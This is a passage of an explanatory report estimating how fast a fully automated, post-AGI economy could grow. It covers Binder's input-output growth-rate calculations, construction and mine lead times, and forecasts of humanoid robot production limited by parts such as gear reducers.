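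For hundreds of industries, the calculation uses three matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers:

- The input matrix, *M*, gives the amount of each product that each industry uses up per unit of its own output. In the example, its only entry other than zero is 0.4.
- The capital matrix, *C*, gives the equipment that each industry must have per unit of yearly output. The entries in the example are 0.5 and 1.
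- The depreciation matrix, *D*, gives the equipment that each industry wears out per unit of output. Here the entries are 0.05 and 0.1.

Let *x* be the list of what every industry makes in a year, and *g* the growth rate. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate, then

*x = Mx + Dx + gCx*.

In words, everything the industries make goes into other products, into replacing worn-out equipment or into expansion. Rearranging the equation gives

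*(I − M − D)⁻¹Cx = (1/g)x*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Multiplying a list of outputs by the matrix on the left usually alters its proportions. A list that keeps its proportions, and only gets larger or smaller, is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which its size changes is the eigenvalue. The eigenvector therefore gives the mix of industries that can keep growing in step, and the eigenvalue is 1/*g*. A theorem by Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius guarantees that, if every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, only one such mix has a positive output in all of them. It belongs to the largest eigenvalue. In the two-industry economy, the mix is 100 machines to 40 units of material and the eigenvalue is 0.99, which gives the same growth rate of 1.01.

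### The rate for American industry

Binder filled in these matrices for 398 American industries, using the 2017 tables, the latest with that much detail. For the capital matrix, he combined official estimates of each industry's stock of equipment and buildings with a breakdown of that stock into about 60 types, from lathes to warehouses. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%. He added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations, since private industry could not run without them.

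If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the maximum balanced growth rate would be 0.61 per year, and the economy would double in about 14 months. Longer hours would shorten the doubling time. Binder bases his figures for longer hours mainly on a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce under different conditions. In the survey's "emergency" case, plants run around the clock as in wartime but still stop for maintenance and tool changes.

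| How plants operate | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency hours | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

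The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between emergency hours and no stops. He assumes machines wear out with age rather than use. If they wore out in proportion to their output, the growth rate would be about 0.03 lower at emergency hours and 0.09 lower with no stops.

To estimate the cost of replacing workers, Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it can run around the clock. At $30 an hour, its work would cover that price in six weeks. The AI that controls it would run in a data centre, as would the AI that replaces office workers. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing it would take to match a human brain, which implies that one server with eight chips could replace about 130 workers. The server would cost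 $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

Adding these costs lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79 at emergency hours. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up nearly 20%, up from about 5% today, and machinery 17%, up from 1%. So the growth rate depends mainly on ordinary buildings and machines, and the economy can take almost a year to double even if a robot earns back its price in six weeks.

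A table in Binder's later essay shows that a tenfold increase in the cost of replacing workers would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though he writes that the effect would not be significant. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards. The cost could be even higher, because Carlsmith's range extends to about 100 times his central estimate. At that level, one server would replace a single worker or slightly more and would take almost five years to earn back its price at today's wages. Binder expects the cost of any given level of AI ability to keep falling quickly, so this slowdown might not last long.

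Binder also allows for poorer ores, costlier energy and the time it takes to build things. With these included, the growth rate is 0.59 a year at emergency hours and 0.95 with no stops, so the economy doubles in 14 months and nine months respectively. Binder still assumes that the economy has already reached its fastest-growing mix of industries and that its owners reinvest all its output.

Results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour, present hours and a coarser division into 45 industries, the rate is 0.54 both for the United States and on average for 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39, and France the highest, at 0.68. Binder leaves out Ireland, where multinational companies book profits from factories elsewhere, and Britain, whose capital figures look unreliable. He found no suitable data for China but expects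 a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

This agreement shows that the result is not peculiar to American industry. But the gap between Germany and France is hard to explain physically, since their factories use much the same machines. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in how statisticians value old equipment. If so, accounting methods alone could make any one country's rate wrong by about a third.

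### What if factories changed their methods?

All these rates assume that factories operate as they did in 2017, except that robots and computers do the work. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Full automation would reverse both conditions. Binder reaches his shorter estimate of four to eight months, or a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, by assuming that factories would adapt. He considers only methods that already exist or that American industry used in the past.

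The change Binder trusts most is removing everything that exists only for workers. A mining company without human employees needs no head office, canteen or payroll department, and its trucks need no cabs. Binder went through the tables row by row, removing such items and cutting the cost of some other equipment by 10%. Offices accounted for most of the savings. With building times cut to the fastest anyone has demonstrated, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

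Better management would add less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Some of this gap reflects location, pricing and measurement error, and Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of it. That would raise output by little more than 10%, far less than the two- to fourfold gain Forethought estimates.

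Equipment would also become cheaper and less durable. Suppose one building costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $80 and lasts 15. At an interest rate of 5%, the sturdy building costs about $8.30 a year in interest and wear, and the flimsy one $9.30. But if money could earn 70% a year, the sturdy one would cost $73 a year and the flimsy one $61. In an economy that doubled every year, the capital stock would grow a billion-fold over the sturdy building's 30-year life, so the building's last 20 years would hardly matter.

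Lastly, factories could use more labour and less equipment. In Binder's calculation, robots and computers would replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's present wage, so companies would save money by using robot labour for many tasks they now do with expensive machinery. He calculates that half of all industries would cut their ordinary equipment per unit of output by more than half, and that half of industries would more than double their use of robots and computing.

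He used old input-output tables to check this last idea against real factories, and found that the American economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed to make each tonne of steel. A robot economy might do better with a 1947 mill that employed 50 people than with a modern one that employs five and uses a great deal of machinery.

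He found 97 products that are similar enough to compare across the years, and had a program choose the cheapest recipe for each from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Each recipe came with suppliers from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter had to use 1972 builders and law firms. The exceptions were robots and computers, which always came from 2017. The program chose recipes from the oldest tables for most heavy materials and from the 1987 table for most machinery.

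| Methods, at emergency hours | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing provided for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6½ months |
| Nothing provided for human workers, plus the most comparable old recipes | 1.12 | 7 months |
| All comparable old recipes, plus every change except the calculated shift to labour | 1.69–1.84 | 4½–5 months |

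Binder warns most strongly about the calculated shift from equipment to labour. He says its results "should not be taken too seriously", because he had to extend economists' measurements of how factories respond to small wage changes to a fall of more than 90%. He is also less sure about cheaper equipment than about offices or management, since the limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get came from the AI model Claude and weren't based on measurements. When he adds better management to the old recipes, the gain from management becomes the doubtful part, since nobody knows how far the best plants of 1947 were ahead of the average.

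Of the old recipes, he is most confident in those for products he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, which give the rate of 1.12 in the table. The recipes that give faster rates depend on products that have changed over the years, or on comparing inflation-adjusted sales. A growth rate a little above 1, which means doubling every seven or eight months, is therefore much better supported than a rate close to 2.

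Doubling every three weeks would require a growth rate of 12, about 15 times the 0.79 for present methods and more than six times the highest rate in the table. Binder doubts that existing or past methods could go much beyond 2, so growth much faster than that would need machines that nobody has yet built.

### How reliable is the calculation?

The tables are in dollars, but growth depends on physical quantities. This makes no difference if each product has a single price. If the price of material in the two-industry economy doubles, each machine contains twice as many dollars' worth of material, but each dollar's worth of material takes half as much equipment to make. The two changes cancel, so the growth rate is still 1.01.

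Averaging also introduces error. Even with 398 industries, a single entry can cover many products, some of which take far more equipment to make than others. If a fast-growing economy needed mainly the products that take more equipment, it would grow more slowly than the average suggests. The error could also go the other way. Binder found that the American rate was 0.61 with 398 industries but 0.54 with 45, and he thinks finer detail would raise the results for other countries too. But his equipment figures, which matter most for growth, cover only about 70 groups of industries, and each of the 398 industries is given the average for its group.

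Official accounts also reduce the value of a machine as it ages. A ten-year-old press may be listed at half its original price but still stamp out as many parts as when it was new. A growing economy would have to build another press like it at full cost. Where this is common, Binder's figures understate how much equipment the economy would need, so his growth rates are too high. New presses would need few replacements for some years, which partly offsets the error.

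He also treats the United States as a closed economy, so he counts imported parts as if American factories had made them with American methods. This is reasonable for steel or car parts but riskier for products the country mostly buys abroad, such as the most advanced chips, because the tables contain little evidence about what it takes to make them.

Assuming fixed proportions of inputs makes the basic estimate cautious in one respect, since factories would drop methods that were no longer profitable. But it also makes the estimate optimistic, because the average proportions come from plants whose experienced staff solved their early problems years ago, and the model assumes that each new plant will work as well from the start. It therefore leaves out start-up problems, which robots could reduce by sharing what they learned.

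The largest assumption is that the robots work. Binder argues that suitable hardware has existed for decades. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. An AI that could do every job people can do remotely, including those that need spatial reasoning and quick reactions, could operate these machines instead. Their past use is good evidence that machines can do skilled work under competent control, but weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply, because people used remote control only where nobody could be present.

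Slow or fragile robots would not invalidate the estimate. If robots took twice as long as people on every task, the economy would need twice as many of them, and even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots would leave a doubling time of a year and a half at emergency hours. Robots that could not do certain tasks at all would be a bigger problem, because the supply of human workers would eventually limit growth again. The faster estimates are more sensitive to this problem, because factories that save on machinery by using 1947 methods need many more workers.

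Forethought's factory comparison and Binder's matrices both give an estimate of roughly a year, but they are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the comparison, and both estimates use the same Bureau's accounts of American capital. Binder's appendices contain the equations, data sources and results for other countries. He says that he wrote them with heavy help from AI and that they are less polished than the rest. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The method is standard and the data are public, so another economist could reproduce the calculation to check it.

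In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because a maximum growth rate is how fast the machines could multiply if AI could run them all and their owners wanted only to make more of them. Other evidence is needed to judge how likely those two conditions are.

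## How much do building times slow growth?

A new factory uses up steel, concrete and machine time for months before it makes anything. The basic growth rates for American industry, such as 0.79 per year at emergency hours, are calculated as if new equipment started work the moment it was finished. Including the wait moderately slows an economy that doubles about once a year. At a doubling time of three weeks, eight doublings would have to pass before even one of the fastest-built car factories in the world was ready.

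### The cost of waiting

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a new plant or machine and its first useful output. Suppose all output goes into new capital and nothing wears out. Without a lag, the capital stock would grow at the rate *a*, the amount of new capital that one unit of capital can produce in a year.

Now suppose each new unit starts work only after *T* years. The units that start work today came from the output of the stock that existed *T* years ago. If the economy grows at the rate *g*, that earlier stock was smaller than today's by a factor of *e^(gT)*, so the new units are a smaller addition to today's stock. The growth rate is therefore

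*g = a e^(−gT)*.

The factor *e^(gT)* doubles each time the economy doubles during the lag. So *a* has to be twice *g* if the economy doubles once in that time, four times *g* if it doubles twice, and about a thousand times *g* if it doubles ten times.

The inverse, 1/*a*, is the time capital takes to produce its own value. The table gives the longest time it could take at each speed of growth.

| Economy doubles every | No lag | One-week lag | Three-month lag | One-year lag |
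|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 17 months | 17 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Three months | 4.3 months | 4.1 months | 2.2 months | 8 days |
| Three weeks | 30 days | 24 days | 1½ days | 15 seconds |

A three-month building time barely slows an economy that doubles about once a year. An economy that would double in 12 months if building were instant would take 14 months instead. For an economy to double every three weeks with the same building time, each billion dollars' worth of mines, power stations and factories would have to produce another billion dollars' worth every day and a half. With a building time of one week, they would have to do so only about every 24 days.

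More productive machines speed up growth almost in proportion when the lag is short compared with the doubling time, but they help much less when it is long. With a three-month lag, raising *a* from 1 to 2 increases the growth rate by about 70%, but raising it from 100 to 200 increases it by only about 20%. At that point, halving the lag would increase the growth rate three times as much as doubling the machines' productivity. With a one-year lag, making capital a thousand times as productive would cut the doubling time only from 15 months to seven weeks.

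The equation also implies that a factory can take longer to build than the economy takes to double, as long as it earns back its cost quickly enough afterwards. If factories took six months to build and the economy doubled every five, capital would have to repay its cost in about three months, compared with seven if building were instant. That would be difficult, but it is a much weaker requirement than the one Forethought gives. Forethought writes that for robots to double in five months, builders would have to put up factories in weeks rather than the usual one to two years, about 50 times as fast.

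### How long things take to build

Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and the machines inside them take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year to arrive. Exyte, a company that builds chip plants, reports in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* that these plants take an average of 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States, from permits and design to handover. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock.

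| Project | Usual time | A fast example |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1–2 years | 168 days (Tesla, Shanghai) |
| Data centre | 12–18 months | 122 days (xAI, Memphis) |
| Chip plant | 38 months (US) | 19 months (Taiwanese average) |
| Solar farm | 6–18 months | 8 months for 648 megawatts (Kamuthi, India) |
| Gas power station | 2–3 years | 27 months for three very large plants (Egypt) |
| Nuclear reactor | 5–10 years | 39 months (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan) |
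| Long transmission line | 2–4 years | About 3 years for 3,300 kilometres (China) |
| Mine | 2–3 years | – |

Except for the chip plants, these times leave out most of the time spent on permits and planning. They are rough, because builders disagree about when a project starts and ends. Tesla's 168 days, for example, cover building the factory but not starting production. The company broke ground in January 2019 and handed over the first cars at the end of that year.

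The record for data centres also relied on things built beforehand. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved into an empty appliance factory, brought in gas turbines on trailers because the local grid could not yet supply enough power, and bought 100,000 chips that other companies had already made. A more extreme example is the cargo ship that an American shipyard launched in 1942, less than five days after laying the keel. Its workers had already spent weeks welding together large sections of the hull.

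In each case, much of the work took place before the recorded build time began or in suppliers' factories. The records are good evidence that assembly can go very fast when the parts are ready. They are much weaker evidence about how fast a whole economy could grow, because it would have to expand the factories that make the turbines, chips and hull plates at the same pace.

Permits account for much of the difference between ordinary and record building times, especially for projects that cross other people's land. The developers of SunZia, a 900-kilometre power line in the American Southwest, took about 17 years to reach the start of construction in 2023, and planned to finish building in less than three. Robots would speed up only the construction, but a government could shorten the 17 years before it by changing the law. Any physical limit on growth therefore has to come from the construction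 work itself.

Fast growth would also change what people chose to build. In an economy that doubled every year, a reactor that took five years to build would start running when the economy was 32 times as large as when work began. Investors would prefer projects they could finish in months, even if they cost more.

### The effect on American industry

Present accounts already include some of the cost of waiting. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of a factory, because its owners have money tied up before they can sell anything. In an economy with a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the same resources could have multiplied fivefold in those two years. Binder includes this larger loss in his model of American industry and finds the growth rate at which the model balances. He has to use repeated approximation, because slower growth reduces the loss from waiting, which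 in turn allows faster growth.

Binder treats the lag as about half the construction time, because builders buy materials throughout construction. If a building takes six months, some materials wait six months and others go in just before the end, so the average wait is about three months. He uses one lag for buildings and other structures and another for equipment, which each make up roughly half of the capital in his fast-growing economy.

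| Lag for equipment | Structures: none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The figures are annual growth rates at emergency hours. Even in the slowest case, where structures take about four years to build and equipment takes a year, the economy doubles every 18 months.

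For his main estimate, Binder assumes lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. These lags lower his growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59 at emergency hours and from 1.20 to 0.95 with no stops. The faster economy loses a larger share of its growth, as the equation predicts. A six-month lag means about a year of construction. Binder considers this cautious because he thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months.

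In his later essay on changed production methods, Binder replaces the two lags with separate ones for each industry. He adds the time heavy plants need to start working properly, and the time steel and other inputs spend in production and in transit. He also assumes that no permits are needed and that robots would match the fastest demonstrated building times. These changes give a rate of 0.68 for 2017 methods in that essay, about a seventh below the 0.79 without lags.

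Some of the assumptions behind that figure are optimistic. For example, Binder cuts most start-up and production times to about a third of their present length, without evidence that every industry could do this. But the result doesn't depend much on these assumptions, since the earlier table shows fairly modest losses even with lags several times as long. At growth rates around 1 a year, lags can lengthen a doubling time of 10 months to 12 or 18 months, but not to 10 years.

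Much faster growth would be different, partly because the shortcut of halving the construction time no longer works. Suppose an economy that doubles every three weeks spends evenly on a factory over Tesla's 168 days. Half of that is 84 days, or four doublings, so by the shortcut the factory would cost 16 times as much as it would without the wait. But the first materials are used eight doublings before the factory opens, when the economy is 256 times smaller, so they add far more to the cost than the last ones. Averaged over the whole period, the factor is 46. Capital would then have to repay itself in about 16 hours. Builders could reduce the factor by installing the most expensive machines last, but they would still need foundations and a roof first.

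### Processes that resist hurry

More robots can shorten many jobs by working in parallel. But some processes take time because of chemistry or heat, and a larger crew doesn't speed them up. In his later essay, Binder keeps a minimum time for several of these, including hardening concrete, drying furnace linings and bringing chip plants up to full production.

Concrete hardens as cement reacts with water. Engineers usually specify the strength it should reach after 28 days, although builders can put some weight on it much earlier. Fast-setting cement or steam can shorten the wait to about a day. Binder allows two weeks for concrete parts cast in a factory. Builders could also bolt together steel frames and use less concrete, so this delay is probably one of the easier ones to avoid.

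Furnaces are harder to rush. Many have linings that contain water when new, and trapped steam can blow the lining apart if operators heat it too quickly. Drying a lining can take days or weeks. Coke ovens, which make fuel for blast furnaces, have silica brick walls that expand as they warm up, and operators typically spend two to three months heating a new set to working temperature. Other ways of making steel don't use coke, but they still need hot, lined furnaces.

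A chip plant needs months of adjustment after it is built. A silicon wafer takes about 90 days to pass through the many hundreds of steps in an advanced plant, and a small error in any step can ruin the chips. Engineers can test parts of the process separately, but they can't see how the whole process performs until finished wafers come out, so four complete rounds of correction would take about a year. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by an engineer who works on this problem, expects AI to be useful for tracing the causes of defects and suggests it could plan and design plants ten times as fast. Better diagnosis would reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still last as long as a wafer takes to pass through the plant. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says chip production is probably the slowest of the feedback loops through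 which AI could speed up its own development.

Most ordinary production times are too short to matter in an economy that doubles yearly. Binder allows about three days for steel and a week for aluminium or cement at present speeds, and one to three weeks for most manufactured goods. A large transformer takes about three months and an airliner nine to twelve months.

Building times would matter a great deal in an economy that doubled every three weeks, because they add up along the supply chain. Suppose iron ore spends two weeks at sea, a mill takes three days to make steel from it, one factory takes two weeks to turn the steel into parts, and another takes two weeks to build a machine from them. The economy would have to double more than twice before the machine left the factory. If all capital were made this way, it would have to produce output worth as much as itself in about a week, even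 if robots could install every machine instantly. Making everything on one site would remove the sea voyage. Shortening the other steps would require faster furnaces and machine tools, since extra robots would mostly wait for them.

### Why a backlog is not a building time

Some of the longest waits in industry today are for electrical equipment. *The Physical Cliff* (Saville, 2026) reports that in March 2026, buyers faced a wait of about 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a generator to the grid. Only three companies make the heaviest gas turbines, and they had orders booked into 2029. Saville's figures are second-hand, and he has an interest in drawing attention to manufacturing delays because he runs a company that sells AI to machine shops. But *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, an opinion article in Scientific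 American, also puts the wait for electrical equipment at more than two years.

Buyers spend most of that time waiting in a queue. According to Saville, workers need some weeks to wind a large transformer by hand, and testing takes another two to four. Suppose a factory finishes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 250. The next customer will wait two and a half years, although each transformer spends only three months in the factory. If a second factory of the same size took half the orders, the wait would fall to 15 months, even though each transformer would take just as long to make.

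Binder therefore leaves queues out of his growth rates and counts only the time it takes to make each product. This is right for an economy whose industries are already in balance, because transformer factories would then be growing as fast as everything that needs transformers.

But a real automated economy would begin with the factories that exist now, and could buy only as many transformers as they produce. Outbidding another customer for a transformer would not increase the total. Robots could add night shifts and replace the skilled winders, many of whom are close to retirement. (Saville argues that nobody can automate the winders' work, but a fully automated economy would by definition have done so.) Raising output further would require new factories. Hitachi Energy, for example, is spending $457 million on one in Virginia that it plans to open in 2028.

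A new transformer factory also needs a special steel for the transformer cores. The steel's crystals all point in nearly the same direction, which reduces the energy lost as heat. Saville estimates that a new plant for this steel takes three to five years, and cites a Chinese production line that started in 2023 and was still working up to full output in 2026. The United States has only one producer. A queue for one product may therefore reflect a real construction lag for another, two or three steps back in the supply chain.

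A queue of orders can slow the first few doublings even though it has no effect on the long-run growth rate. It can also make a shortage look worse than it is, because customers who expect a long wait order early, and some order from several suppliers and cancel later.

### The argument about mines

Mines have some of the longest lead times in industry. The data company S&P Global measures them from the discovery of a deposit to first production. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) gives an average of 16 years for 232 mines and mining projects. The 203 operating mines took an average of 14 years. The other 29 have completed feasibility studies but have not opened, and Manalo expects them to take nearly 30 years on average, mainly because of permitting delays.

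Mines have been taking longer to open after discovery, though perhaps not by as much as headlines suggest. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, compares mines that opened in the 1990s with those that opened in 2020–2024. But the 2026 update includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so any of its mines that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. Manalo (2024) includes older discoveries and finds a smaller increase, from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 for those that opened in 2020–2023.

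Digging accounts for only a small part of the total. Crux Investor divides S&P's average of 16.3 years into three stages:

- Discovery, exploration and studies take 12.3 years.
- Getting from the studies to the start of construction takes 1.7 years, much of it spent on finance and permits.
- Construction up to the first production takes 2.3 years.

Even exploration involves a lot of waiting. Companies may leave a deposit undeveloped for years when metal prices are low or money is short. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia opened 32 years after the deposit was discovered, partly because its owners had trouble raising funds. Robots could drill many test holes at once, and the first new mines could use deposits that geologists have already studied.

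Differences between countries also suggest that the delay is mostly legal and financial. S&P Global (2024) puts the average at almost 29 years in the United States, longer than anywhere except Zambia, but that figure depends on assumptions about projects that have not opened yet, and Manalo (2025) gives only 19. The Deep Dive reports 27 years for Canada from the same S&P study, but 10 to 15 for Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Harder digging doesn't explain a gap that large, though some deposits are difficult to mine. The copper at Resolution in Arizona, a site sacred to several Native American tribes, lies about a kilometre underground, so the mine would take longer than usual to build even if it had every permit.

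A commenter on Forethought's account of the industrial explosion used figures like these to argue that its timescales were far too short. He cited more than a decade for exploration and studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and setting up production. He also asked who would pay for new mines if AI sharply raised interest rates.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the piece with Rose Hadshar, asked how much of the delay was bureaucracy and how much faster robots could build if they worked day and night. He argued that the economy could double in less than three years even if every mine took three years to build. If the number of robots doubled every year, they could start more mines each year, and the number of mines would grow eightfold every three years. Mining would take up a larger share of the robots' work, but he thought this was manageable because mines cost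 much less than the rest of industry's equipment. He accepted that high interest rates would make mines more expensive, but said owners could build them with their own robots and choose cheaper equipment that wore out sooner.

At yearly doubling, Davidson's reply is convincing. Waiting three years slows growth roughly as much as needing eight times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. In Binder's model, even ten times as much equipment in copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would reduce the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. The same increase for iron, gold and the remaining metal ores would reduce it to 0.71. For oil and gas, it would reduce the rate to 0.41, but drilling a shale well takes weeks or months rather than years. Someone would still have to start the new mines three years before the economy needs them, and until the first ones open, all the metal has to come from existing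 mines and scrap.

The reply fails if the economy doubles every three weeks. The economy would double 52 times in the three years it takes to build a mine, so anyone starting one would have to plan for an economy about 4.5 quadrillion times as large. The world now mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. To reach that level, such an economy would have had to start the necessary mines when it was producing copper at a rate of five milligrams a year.

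An economy could double a few times in quick succession by using up stockpiles and scrap. To keep doubling that quickly, it would need mines that open much faster. For the wait to slow growth no more than it does in Davidson's example, the economy could double only three times while a mine was under construction, which would leave nine weeks from the first digging to the first metal. Excavators can open a gravel pit in that time, but nobody has built a large copper mine nearly that fast. A copper mine also needs a mill to crush the ore and a smelter to turn it into metal.

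## How fast could robots and chips be produced?

Robot crews could shorten building times, but only once there are enough robots and enough chips to control them. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and could probably make several million a year by the end of 2030. Precision gears would limit production at first. Chips would probably become the tighter limit a few doublings later, or from the start if AI needs far more computing than expected.

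### Robots in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company had tested it in humanoid robots from the American firm Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers with a success rate of 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

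Google DeepMind calls the test a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts there were, how long they took or how fast the line ran. If the 96% is per bracket, a robot that picked one every ten seconds would make about 14 mistakes an hour. A job with 20 steps, each 96% reliable, would succeed less than half the time.

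Results on other tasks are more uneven but show fast progress. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, up from 0% for an earlier model, 75% for taking down a hanging cup, up from 29%, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0%.

Tesla has some of the largest robot production plans. In October 2026 it announced "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that the company has installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, expects reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer". 郭 (2026), in *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*, gives the target as 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year.

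Tesla has not disclosed how many Optimus robots it has made. Musk said the robots still need better AI, more reliable mechanics and longer working lives, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Each robot contains about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build them. The hands are the hardest part to get right.

Tesla is also building a factory in Texas, where it eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year. Construction began in late March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September (Zhou 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*). The building may therefore be ready well before the supply of parts is.

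### How fast production could grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people still run the factories, so their figures describe the period before robots build many other robots.

They start with present trends:

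| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3½ years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2¾ years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt that this pace will last, because production started from very small numbers and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, since customers use these for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers also sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does.

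A sudden rise in demand would speed up production. To estimate by how much, Denain and Rivière compared annual output growth before and after wartime jumps in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
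| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
| Small remotely piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

For planes and tanks, the yearly growth factor rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its earlier level, and Denain and Rivière apply this range to robots. In their example, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and production is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5- to 5.5-fold growth a year. After three years, production would be roughly 10 to 30 million robots a year.

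One weakness of this method is that it gives the largest boost to whatever was already growing fastest, so the result depends heavily on the nine months that Denain and Rivière assumed for humanoids. Governments at war could also order car companies to make tanks. But robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more to their buyers than any product in the table, and manufacturers would have much more money to spend on solving problems.

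### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière check whether factories and suppliers could keep up with a jump in demand. Building a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if cost didn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Production therefore could not rise far above its current trend in the first months after the jump.

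One estimate of the factory space required is based on a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. The estimate assumes the plant will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, which is close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories make. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. This would be manageable for the world economy. But the plant now makes at most 500 robots a year, and at its current output per square foot, the factories would need 12 times as much space.

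Parts are a more serious limit. An actuator, the unit that moves a robot's joint, combines a motor with sensors and either gears or a screw. Motors spin fast but with little force, so most joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that lowers the speed and increases the force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The table shows how many humanoids a year the world's current output of each part could supply if all of it went to humanoids.

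| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
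| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

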